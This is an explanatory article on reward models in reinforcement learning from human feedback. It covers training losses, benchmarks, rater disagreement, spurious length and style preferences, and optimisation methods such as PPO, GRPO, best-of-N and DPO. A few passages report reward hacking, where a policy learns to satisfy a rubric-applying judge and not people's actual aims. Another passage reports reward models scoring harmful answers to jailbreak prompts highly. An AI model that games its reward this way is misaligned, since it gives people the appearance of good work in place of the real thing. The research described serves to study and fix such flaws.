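# Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the biases found by testing their scores word by word

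## What is a reward model, and why do AI developers use one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that answer. AI companies train it on records of human choices between answers, then use its scores to train a chatbot to give high-scoring answers more often. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Users never see the reward model, and developers have mostly treated it as a single-use tool. But it turns human judgements into the scores that train the chatbot, so a quirk in those scores can become a pattern in the finished chatbot's answers.

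### From predicting text to following instructions

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, an emoji, blank space or a piece of computer code. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemma models about 256,000, according to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, a 2025 University of Oxford study by Christian, Kirk and colleagues. Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

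The model acquires this ability in pretraining. Developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts the next token better. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a pretraining collection of more than 32 trillion tokens, including web pages, mathematics, code and scientific papers.

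A pretrained model is good at continuing text, which is a different skill from answering a question. Given a question about tax law, it may well produce four more questions, because plenty of web pages contain lists of questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

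In instruction tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the model to reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. The training teaches the model to respond like an assistant, but it is laborious because people have to write every example. The examples also don't show which of the model's own answers are better than others.

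### Why there is no formula for a good answer

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number, and changes to get higher numbers in future. In a video game, the number is the score on the screen. An answer to "How should I tell my boss I'm leaving?" has no built-in score, so someone has to provide one.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty of specifying a reward with the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how. A rough formula is easy to write, but a system that maximises it will often find behaviour that scores well without doing what the formula's writer wanted. Writing a formula for good prose is no easier. It could count spelling mistakes or measure the overlap with a reference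 answer, but a fluent, well-spelled, useless reply would do fine on both.

People can still recognise a good result when they see one. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people two short clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. In some domains people found this easier than giving a score, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what they wanted. But reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can watch, so the researchers trained a second network to predict the human choices and used it to provide the rewards.

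The method needed little human effort. The clips lasted one or two seconds, contractors took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which the researchers had no obvious formula.

### The three steps of RLHF

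Other researchers applied the method to language models, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending, and called the resulting model InstructGPT. Their procedure, still the standard one to learn from, starts with an instruction-tuned model and continues in three steps.

The first step is to collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label saying which one a person preferred. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to get pairs because K ranked answers yield K(K−1)/2 of them, or between 6 and 36 per prompt. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

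These labels record the contractors' opinions, and any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. The opinions also depended on the instructions they were given. Contractors were told to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

In the second step, developers train the reward model on the pairs. Ouyang and colleagues took an instruction-tuned language model, removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, and trained the rest to produce a single number. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected answer's score. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters, because this saved computing power and training at 175 billion could be unstable. To test whether it had learned only the preferences of particular people, they split the contractors into five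 groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups used in training. That is close to how well one contractor could predict another's choices, given how often they disagreed.

Developers build a reward model by training an existing language model, called the base model, on the preference pairs. The reward model keeps what the base model learned in pretraining, and the preference pairs add relatively little to it.

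The third step needs no human labels. The language model, called the policy in this role, writes answers to a new set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm also applies a penalty if the policy drifts too far from the original model. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

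Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had matched the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

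### The place of reward models in 2026

In 2022 a learned reward model was almost the only way to do this, but developers now have several. Some train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, a method called direct preference optimisation. The bigger change is for tasks where a computer can check the result. For mathematics and code, the reward can be whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests.

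For answers a computer cannot check, many developers have turned to a language-model judge, an ordinary language model that reads an answer and grades it against written criteria, known as a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026) lists human feedback, checkable rewards and rubrics as ways of doing reinforcement learning in post-training, the stage after pretraining. Developers also combine these methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that they help even in mathematics, where they can penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

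Published training methods differ in how much of the older reward model design they keep. DeepSeek made the largest change, replacing the reward model that outputs only a number, for tasks that are hard to check, with the language model itself, which both writes answers and grades them against rubrics. DeepSeek also trained the model to grade, and reports needing only a small set of human annotations. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from Zhipu AI, describes a mix of fixed rules, trained reward models and language-model judges. The judges were harder to exploit, but their scores varied more. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an intermediate design from StepFun. For tasks that can't be checked, its reward model is a language model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, but StepFun trained it on human-style preference pairs with much the same loss function as the older kind.

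In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) still call reward models "the predominant mechanism in RLHF" and say that millions of human judgements go into them. They see a trade-off with rubrics, which a person can read and edit but whose fit to human preferences rests on a small sample. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert likewise describes preference tuning, used carefully, as central to modern post-training.

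Single-number reward models are no longer the only option, and at least one leading developer has abandoned them. Umer, Mohsin and Bilal (2026) argue in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* that quality has many dimensions, and that a policy trained against one number will collapse onto whichever dimension affects the number most. The alternatives have a similar problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy trained on rubrics learns to pass the rubric as the judge, itself a pretrained language model, applies it, which is still a stand-in for what people want.

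### What the benchmarks measure

Developers used to test reward models mainly on preference data left over from earlier projects, where human disagreement limited accuracy to about 60 to 70%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced the first standard test, *RewardBench*. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. They looked for pairs with a definite reason for the preference, such as a factual error or a bug. In many of the coding examples, the two answers differ by only a token or two. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets a point if the chosen one scores higher. Guessing would give 50%, and the best open model in the paper reached 89%.

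As scores on RewardBench rose, the test became less informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (October 2024) reported that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models after RLHF. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder version in *RewardBench 2*. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, most of them real user requests that had not appeared in other tests. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so a random guess is right only 25% of the time. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

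The new benchmark scores predict how well a reward model works in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with N set to 16, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the results. The link was much weaker for RLHF itself. In training runs with 17 reward models, those scoring anywhere from a mediocre 49.8 to a good 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, even if the reward model had a top score. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF.

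Small differences in leaderboard scores mean even less. RewardBench's developers found that changing how many examples the computer processed at once moved one strong model's accuracy from 76.4% to 77.6%, as reported in Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*. They estimate that most such results have an unavoidable error of 1 to 3%.

A more basic limit is that accuracy depends only on which answer scored higher. When the correct answer is also longer or more cheerful, a reward model that prefers it for that reason gets the same point as one that prefers it because it is correct. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't affect accuracy, and neither do answers that the test leaves out. Two reward models could therefore tie on all of RewardBench 2 and still disagree strongly about answers outside it. One of the benchmark's domains, with 102 prompts,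 tests a little more. It has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", for which a reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer and avoid strong favourites among the correct ones.

### Why outsiders had so little to study

Lambert and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers document and test reward models far less than language models. This was partly because researchers had less access to reward models. When Christian and colleagues wrote their study, Meta, Google and Mistral had released language models that anyone could download, but the study reported that "no major industry or nonprofit lab" had openly released a reward model. That changed in June 2025, the month they presented the study, when the Allen Institute for AI, a large nonprofit lab, released several of its own reward models along with RewardBench 2.

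The Oxford researchers therefore worked with reward models that smaller companies, academics and hobbyists had shared. They took nine of the top twenty models on the RewardBench leaderboard as of January 14, 2025, plus the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters, which was 31st. All ten were built on Llama 3 or Gemma 2 models, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. Companies rarely let outsiders examine their reward models, so it is hard to say how closely these ten resemble the ones behind commercial chatbots. Even the companies may not know their own reward models very well. Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI write that reward models can learn "behaviors we do not fully understand".

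## How does a reward model turn an answer into a number?

A reward model differs from the language model it was built from only in its last step. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides a language model into two parts. The larger part, the backbone, turns a text into a hidden representation, which is a list of numbers, typically a few thousand. The output layer then turns that list into next-token probabilities. A reward model replaces the output layer with a much smaller layer, the head, which produces the score.

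The prompt and the answer go in together as one text. The backbone computes a hidden representation at every token, and each representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the one at the last token can reflect the whole answer, so the head uses that one. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, the head works on the token that marks the end of the response. It has one weight for each number in the representation, multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products:

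r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, h the hidden representation and u the list of weights. Some versions also add a constant.

Suppose, for example, that a representation has only three numbers and the weights are (1, 0.5, 1). Answer A has the representation (0.5, −1, 2), so its score is 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 2.0. Answer B has the representation (1.5, 0, −1), so its score is 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5.

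Only the head is new, and the rest of the reward model comes from the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show that this inheritance affects the scores.

### From two scores to a prediction

The head's weights mean nothing until developers train them on preference pairs. To do that, they need a rule connecting scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It says that the chance of people preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

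P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. In the miniature example, the gap between the scores is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 82% of the time.

Training compares this prediction with the label. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

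loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, if the labelers preferred A, and −log 0.18, or about 1.70, if they preferred B.

| Gap (A minus B) | Predicted preference for A | Loss if people chose A | Loss if people chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A large gap in the right direction saves little, while a large gap in the wrong direction costs a lot.

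### What one training step does to the scores

After each batch of pairs, the training algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters would increase the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the gradient for one pair, with d for the gap r_chosen − r_rejected, as

(σ(d) − 1) · ∇(r_chosen − r_rejected)

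The first factor is the prediction error, which is always negative, so the step widens the gap by raising the chosen score and lowering the rejected one. The error has size 0.18 when the label agrees with the 82% prediction and 0.82 when the label is reversed, which makes the push about four and a half times as strong.

Suppose the algorithm updates only the head in the miniature, with a step size of 0.1. If people chose A, its score rises from 2.0 to 2.12 and B's falls from 0.5 to 0.42. If they chose B, its score rises from 0.5 to 0.87 and A's falls from 2.0 to 1.47. When 82% of raters choose A and 18% choose B, the gap between the scores settles at 1.5, where the many small updates and the few large ones cancel. When every rater chooses A, no finite gap brings the loss to zero, so training keeps widening the gap.

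The step also changes the scores of answers outside the training pairs, because the same head scores every answer. Razin and colleagues worked out that, if the reward model's backbone stays fixed, an answer's score rises when its hidden representation lines up better with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's, and falls when the reverse is true. They then trained reward models on four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing, with agreement as the preferred answer. The models ranked new paraphrases of those answers perfectly. Language models trained directly on the same pairs, with rewards computed from their output probabilities, ranked the paraphrases correctly only about 2% of the time.

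The policy will write answers that no rater has seen, and a reward model is useful because it can generalise to them. But this also makes the score of an unfamiliar answer depend heavily on what the base model treats as similar to it.

According to Xie and colleagues, the size of each training update should depend on the prediction error, but it also depends on how far apart the two answers' hidden representations are. A refusal and a harmful answer have very different representations in the backbone, so that pair produces a large update, while a correct program and a copy with one bug have almost the same representation and produce a weak update, even if the model has ranked them wrongly. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, the updates still grew with distance. Reasoning pairs in RewardBench got the weakest updates of any category, and rescaling each pair by its distance raised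 accuracy in that category by more than 5%.

### What the numbers do not mean

Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. If the miniature model gave its two answers 102.0 and 100.5 instead of 2.0 and 0.5, the gap would still be 1.5, the prediction 82% and the loss 0.20. The constant can even be different for every prompt. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, put it, for any reward model r there is a whole family of equivalent ones,

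r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where C(x) depends on the prompt but not on the answer. All of them fit the preference data equally well.

Zero therefore has no special meaning, and a negative score doesn't mean the answer is bad. Developers can set the zero point by convention. OpenAI shifted the scores for InstructGPT so that the answers its contractors had written averaged zero. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median score, which is meaningless if each model has its own zero, so they added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

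Comparing scores between prompts is also risky, but less so than the formula suggests. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled 1,512 answers to 378 prompts and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. People had rated the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The sets chosen using six open reward models had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 expected from a random selection. The researchers then subtracted each prompt's typical score, which left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, and the average rating fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained only on preference pairs, it fell by 0.15 to 0.33. So each prompt's offset, which the loss does not constrain, still carried some information about quality, probably because one network scores every prompt and applies the same cues to all of them.

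That doesn't help with comparing scores from two different models. A 4 from one and a 4 from another are measured from different zeros, and often in different units, since developers may modify the loss or train on ratings instead of pairs. Christian and colleagues sorted each model's tokens by score, which avoids both problems because a ranking stays the same if someone adds a constant to all the scores or doubles them. Doubling changes the predictions, though, from 82% to 95% in the miniature, and it also changes how strongly the reward affects a policy during training.

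### Why many reward functions fit the same choices

The free constant is harmless within a single prompt, but there is a more serious ambiguity about what the score responds to. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data, however many pairs there are, and that a spurious feature can then be indistinguishable from one that matters. If the better answer is also the more cheerful one in every training pair, a function that rewards quality and one that rewards cheerfulness can have exactly the same loss.

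The wrong feature can earn reward even if it only partly overlaps with what raters value. Suppose raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and a reward model can detect only which answer is longer. If it gives both answers the same score, its average loss is 0.693. Scoring the longer one 0.41 points higher, the gap that corresponds to a 60% preference, lowers the loss to 0.673. Training will therefore add those points, whether raters like length itself or the extra information that tends to come with it.

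The 60% is realistic. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which the longer answer was chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Although this imbalance is mild, the reward models trained on such data learned a strong correlation between length and score.

Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model on an open dataset, starting from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates style from correctness. Each answer in RM-Bench comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. When the correct answer had the richer style, the model scored it higher than the wrong one 87.6% of the time. When the styles matched, accuracy was 70.6%. When the wrong answer had the richer style, accuracy fell to 42.4%, which is worse than guessing, so style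 could outweigh what the model had learned about correctness.

Chance differences in training can determine which of the many functions that fit the data a developer gets. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks, using the same data and design and varying only the random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. They used five seeds for pretraining and five for the preference stage. On summarising and helpful dialogue, the standard deviation of accuracy was less than one percentage point among models of the same size. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time, which an accuracy test would not have revealed. The models were small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters.

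### When people who disagree share one score

The people who label answers don't all want the same thing. InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed, and a standard reward model has no input for who the rater was. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or a passing mood.

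A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly, as a small example from the paper's proofs shows. Half the raters belong to group 1 and half to group 2, and answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first case, answer B is worth 3 to group 1 and −1 to group 2, so its average value is 1, which is better than A. In the second case, B is worth 1 to group 1 and −3 to group 2, so its average value is −1, which is worse than A. In both cases group 1 picks B and group 2 picks A, so the labels split 50–50 and the reward model gives A and B equal scores. No method that uses only the choices could tell the two cases apart, because the data are identical.

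Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower. A reward model trained this way ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to learn any scores.

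Borda count can rank an answer first even when a majority prefers a different one. In another of their examples, 60% of raters value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer B is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the others, and answer C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average value, at 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and 60% of raters prefer it to either alternative. But 90% prefer B to C, which raises B's Borda count to 0.60, compared with 0.57 for A and 0.33 for C. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these percentages puts B about 0.15 points above A. If C is removed from the data, A comes first. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer included.

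*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head. It also reports that the comparison with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while possible answers are practically endless and the language model changes as developers collect more data.

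The consequences depend on who disagrees and why. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. If 80% of the users giving feedback are well off and would slightly prefer other content, the grant information scores 1.39 points below the alternative, however badly the other 20% need it. Averaging how much the information is worth to each user would favour including it. However, a few people with extreme preferences can dominate an average, and Borda count reduces their influence. When the disagreement is random noise of the same kind for every answer, averaging and Borda count produce the same ranking.

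The researchers also tested a conflict found in real training data, between helpfulness and harmlessness. They took a public dataset with both kinds of label, used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of it so that the prompt no longer indicated which kind applied, and trained reward models on the result. The models then scored 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The model trained only on helpfulness labels gave the harmful answer the higher score in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

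### Reward models with more than one output

One way to handle conflicting labels is to have the network output a distribution of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced the single-number head with one that outputs a mean and a spread, or with one that outputs the probabilities of ten possible scores. A wide spread flags answers on which the labels conflict. This alone didn't help with jailbreaks. When answers were compared by their average scores, the new models scored the harmful answer higher slightly more often than the standard model did. Comparing answers by the 1st percentile of their distributions, a pessimistic estimate, did help. With the ten-output head, the harmful answer then scored higher only 13.4% of the time, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model.

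Multi-objective reward models instead give separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness. Two of the ten models in the 2025 Oxford study, ArmoRM and URM, do this with heads trained on ratings of individual answers. Ratings record how good an answer is as well as which of two is better, so they set the scale's zero point, which comparisons leave undetermined. Training on ratings and training on comparisons can also support each other. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the error in individual scores also lowers an upper limit on the error in predicted preferences.

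Reinforcement learning still needs one number per answer, so developers must choose how to combine the attributes or which part of the distribution to use. In a standard reward model, the mix of raters and pairs in the training data determines this implicitly.

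## How does the score change what the trained model says?

The third step of RLHF rewards the policy for high scores and penalises it for diverging from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this step. The balance between the reward and the penalty determines how far a score can change what the chatbot says.

### The objective and its solution

For each prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

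average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref. It is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the answer divided by the reference model's. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model rarely gave. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

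*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto single high-reward answers.

This problem has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines, by differentiating the objective with respect to each answer's probability and setting the result to zero. That gives log π(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β + a constant, or equivalently

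π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

So each answer's old probability is multiplied by an exponential of its reward, and dividing by Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Weight at β = 1 | New probability at β = 1 | New probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 × e¹ = 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
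| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.30 × e² = 2.22 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 × e⁰ = 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

At β = 1, the average reward rises from 1.10 to 1.53 and the penalty is 0.21, for a total of 1.33. Always answering B would earn a reward of 2 with a penalty of 1.20, and the total of 0.80 is worse than not training at all. At β = 0.5, the penalty for always answering B is only 0.60, so doing so is better than not training, but the mixture in the last column is better still.

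The formulas here divide the reward by β, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Some papers multiply the reward by β instead, which reverses this relationship. They include *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) and a study of inherited values by Christian and colleagues (2026).

### Scale, high scores and rare words

Dividing the solution for one answer by the solution for another removes Z(x):

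π(a|x)/π(b|x) = π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x) · exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b))/β)

The arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores cancels here, as it does in the training loss, but the scale doesn't. Reward and β appear only as a ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. For example, rewards of 2, 4 and 0 at β = 1 would also give 0.18, 0.81 and 0.01. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, and accuracy benchmarks can't detect the difference.

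The exponential also makes high scores matter more than low ones. In the example at β = 1, lowering C's reward by three points, from 0 to −3, raises B's probability only from 0.59 to 0.62, because C had little probability to lose. Raising B's reward by three points instead, from 2 to 5, raises B's probability from 0.59 to 0.97. Christian and colleagues therefore expect a reward model's highest-scoring tokens to show up most in the trained model's behaviour.

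The effect becomes extreme when β is small. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by a fixed factor, which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001 the best policy in effect gives a single answer. The objective itself then favours the loss of variety, so a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably. At every β, the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards stay in the same ratio as in the reference model, so weakening the penalty doesn't make a rare good answer more likely relative to an equally good common one. GX-Chen and colleagues restore variety by adding reward to rare good answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a similar collapse for tasks where an answer is either valid or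 invalid. If the model can't represent the ideal spread over all valid answers, a small β drives it towards fewer and fewer of them.

Whether a high score can rescue a very rare word depends on β. Suppose the reference model gives some word as its answer once in a million times, the reward model scores it 5, and everything else scores 0:

| β | The word's new probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% |
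| 0.5 | 2.2% |
| 0.25 | 99.8% |

If a word has a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen before training, its score must exceed those of the alternatives by β times the natural logarithm of a million, or about 13.8β, for the trained model to choose it half the time. Here β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. The word a reward model scores highest may therefore be one that the trained chatbot almost never uses or one that it uses constantly, and the score alone isn't enough to predict which.

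### How PPO and GRPO approach the solution

Nobody can simply compute the new probabilities for a real chatbot, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Developers instead move towards the solution in many small steps. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the cycle of sampling, scoring and cautious updating, which in more detail goes like this:

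1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer. The program then subtracts β · (log π − log π_ref), so an answer loses reward if the policy has become more likely to give it than the reference model was.
3. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward the policy normally earns in that situation. The actual reward minus this estimate is the advantage.
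4. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set fraction in one round.
5. The updated policy writes new answers, and the cycle starts again.

PPO learns only from answers that the policy writes, which is another obstacle for rare words. If a word appears in one answer in a million, a run that samples 100,000 answers has roughly a 10% chance of producing it at all. If the word never appears, its score has no direct effect, whatever the formula predicts for a perfect optimiser.

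Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, does not use a critic. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the group contains one answer each of A, B and C, with rewards 1, 2 and 0, the advantages are 0, 1.22 and −1.22. GRPO keeps the clipping and the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but applies the penalty as a separate term.

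Doubling all three rewards would leave these advantages unchanged, so the rule that doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β doesn't hold for GRPO. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show that in groups of two the advantages are always +1 and −1, however large the gap between the scores. In larger groups, the relative spacing of the scores still affects the advantages.

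A reward's scale still matters when developers add several rewards together before normalising, because the reward with the widest spread then dominates the total. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), a paper on a medical model, describes this problem when rubric scores of 0 or 1 are combined with continuous reward-model scores. To address this, it puts each reward on a common scale before adding them, using statistics from the model before GRPO began.

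GRPO also settles on a different policy from the one the exponential formula gives. Vojnovic and Yun analysed the policies at which GRPO stops changing, ignoring the clipping. An answer's probability still grows with its advantage, but the formula is different because of the normalisation and because the penalty, as GRPO computes it, acts like a KL divergence with the two models swapped. Undoing both changes brings back the standard solution. They also calculate that at β = 0.04, then the default in a widely used software library, the result may mostly reflect the reward and not the reference model. So the exponential formula is a good guide to the direction of training, but its exact numbers apply to an ideal version of the older algorithm.

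### Using the scores without training

Best-of-N sampling uses the same scores after training by drawing N answers and keeping the one that scores highest. With N = 4 in the three-answer example, the system returns B if at least one of the four draws is B, which has probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76. It returns C only if all four draws are C, which happens 0.2% of the time.

In best-of-N sampling, N takes over the role of β, and only the ranking of the scores matters. It would still return B 76% of the time if B's reward were 200. The usual formula for the distance from the reference model is KL = log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.8 for N = 16 and 8.0 for N = 8,192. Because this distance grows slowly, best-of-N stays close to what the language model would have said anyway. With N = 16, the one-in-a-million word has a 0.0016% chance of being a candidate.

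*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula can overstate the distance. In its examples, best-of-N wins against the reference model almost as often as any method could at the same distance. Best-of-N is less efficient at raising the average reward, according to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). That paper proposes picking one of the N answers at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the reward, instead of always returning the top one. As N grows, this method converges on the same exponential solution that RLHF aims for.

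### Direct preference optimisation and implicit rewards

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. If a reward and a reference model determine the best policy, then a policy and a reference model also determine the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

In the example at β = 1, the logarithms for A, B and C are −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33. These are the original rewards of 1, 2 and 0, each reduced by 1.33, which is log Z. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the Z term that nobody can compute drops out. Substituting what is left into the usual reward model loss gives

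loss = −log σ(β · log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

where all the probabilities are for the same prompt. This is the loss that direct preference optimisation, or DPO, applies to the language model itself, with no need to sample answers during training. As in reward model training, a pair that the model has in the wrong order produces a larger step. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a single-turn dialogue.

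The reward is now implicit, meaning that anyone with both models can calculate it from their probabilities. But the equivalence is between the best solutions of two problems, and finite training can reach very different solutions, as it did in Razin and colleagues' paraphrase experiment.

The same reasoning applies to two language models even if neither was trained from the other. Christian and colleagues explain that, under mild conditions, the second model can be treated as the first fine-tuned on a particular reward. In the convention used here, that reward is β times the log of the ratio of the second model's probability to the first's, plus a constant for each prompt. Researchers can therefore ask what reward would turn one company's model into another's.

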